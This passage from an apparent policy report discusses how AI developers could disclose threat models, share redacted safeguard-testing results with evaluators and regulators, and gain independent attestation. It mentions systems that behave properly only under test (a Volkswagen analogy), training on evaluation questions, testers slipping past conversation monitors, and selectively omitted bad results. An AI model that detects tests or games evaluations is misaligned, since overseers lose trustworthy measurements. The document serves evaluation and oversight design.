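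Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mainly reflects how much priority each company gives it, rather than industry-wide pressures. One company declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses, yet the three highest scorers all focus on business customers. Incentives still matter. All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. The index doesn't score threat models directly, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it makes the companies' own choices a likely explanation for much of the vagueness.

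### What to withhold

Different reasons apply to different parts of a threat model. For each of the ten items, the table lists the reason that seems strongest, judging from the cases.

| Item | Reason with the most force | What a company could justify withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Helps attackers | Specific pathogens, targets and steps |
| Attacker's skill, money and numbers | Nobody can quantify the risk | Nothing, if it labels guesses as guesses |
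| Access route and account | Legal risk of claims about every user | Customers' names |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Helps attackers and competitors | Filter code, training data and detailed rules |
| Attempts and time | Legal risk | Nothing, if records support the figures |
| Outputs to block | Helps attackers | Examples close to the line |
| Version and configuration | Products change | Technical design |
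| Success | Helps attackers; developers can train on the test | Test questions and working jailbreaks |
| Exclusions | Helps attackers | Gaps that are hard to find by trying |
| Review | Legal risk of promises | Nothing |

Even a company that wants to hide its model's design can identify the version it tested. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an arbitrary label that reveals nothing about the model. If the company also labels the version in its product, readers can see whether it is supposed to be the one tested.

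### Graded disclosure

A company can share a detail with some readers without publishing it. Under graded disclosure, the public gets a summary, vetted evaluators get fuller access, and a regulator gets the complete record. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for audits, with redacted reports for outsiders and full ones for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

Harrow could use the paragraph it published as its public summary. Vetted evaluators would also get the filters' detailed rules, transcripts of the February attacks, and access to the model without filters for comparison. The regulator could see all of that, plus the list of bans, the names of the 60 laboratories and the testers' contracts. If all three versions used the same numbering, an evaluator could see exactly what the public one left out.

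Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system summarise it for them.

Parts of this arrangement exist. The EU's AI Office receives full reports while the public gets summaries. Where Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, the reviewers get an unredacted or minimally redacted report. But developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues say developers can strongly influence when such an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

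### When developer and tester both keep secrets

Evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues write $P_M$ for what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ for what it needs from the evaluator, with $P_E$ and $R_E$ for the evaluator's side. A "mutual privacy problem" exists when

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. For example, an evaluator may need a model without safeguards, which the developer is afraid to hand over. The developer may want to watch the evaluator's requests to make sure they stay within agreed limits. The evaluator would rather hide them, because the developer could train on the questions, and because questions about weapons can be dangerous in themselves.

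Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal. Software in some of the company's cars recognised official emissions tests from clues such as the car's speed and the position of its steering wheel, and ran the emission controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

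Outside evaluators mostly work through the developer's API, where the developer can record every question. Some developers offer certain customers a service that retains no data, but it isn't clear that evaluators get this service or could verify that no data is kept. Evaluators also have little bargaining power, because a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse the evaluation.

A trusted intermediary could see both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets and tell each only what it needs to know, though developers would have to give up some control. Cryptographic methods have so far protected the model but not the evaluator's questions. An early demonstration used a secure area of a chip to protect both, but it could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

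Secrecy can also reduce the quality of a test. After one evaluation by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give much of this help without seeing the test, by providing more access and information.

If a developer's safeguards include monitors that read conversations, hiding the tester's requests from the developer would disable part of what the tester wants to measure. The tester can partly solve this by getting permission in advance, using ordinary accounts that the developer can't identify, and never reusing the questions.

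### What independent attestation can add

Readers of a redacted summary still have to trust its author. A company could omit its worst result or redact a passage because it is embarrassing, and readers might not notice. Bommasani and colleagues mention the same weakness in social media reports, which may be inaccurate because outsiders rarely have enough access to check them.

An independent evaluator could read the full version and publish a statement about it. For Harrow, an invented one might read:

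> We read the full report, including all nine redacted passages. Eight contain details that could help an attacker. The ninth contained only a poor test result, which Harrow has now published. We confirmed from logs that all twelve testers spent about 100 hours on version 2.3. We chose 40 transcripts at random and agreed with Harrow's grading of each. Harrow paid us. We did not search its systems for tests that the report leaves out.

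This would give readers good reason to believe that the February test took place and that the remaining redactions are legitimate. But the evaluator wouldn't know if Harrow had run another test in January, got a bad result and left it out of the report.

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They can rule out significant deception only at the highest level. The first level matches the best current practice, and the top two aren't yet feasible. For now, an attestation can show that a summary agrees with the records the evaluator saw, but it can't guarantee that the company provided every relevant record.

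Readers must also trust the evaluator, who may depend on the company for income. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Even an honest evaluator can confirm only that Harrow tested its filters against the attacker it described. The choice of attacker is a matter of judgement, and another expert might disagree with it.
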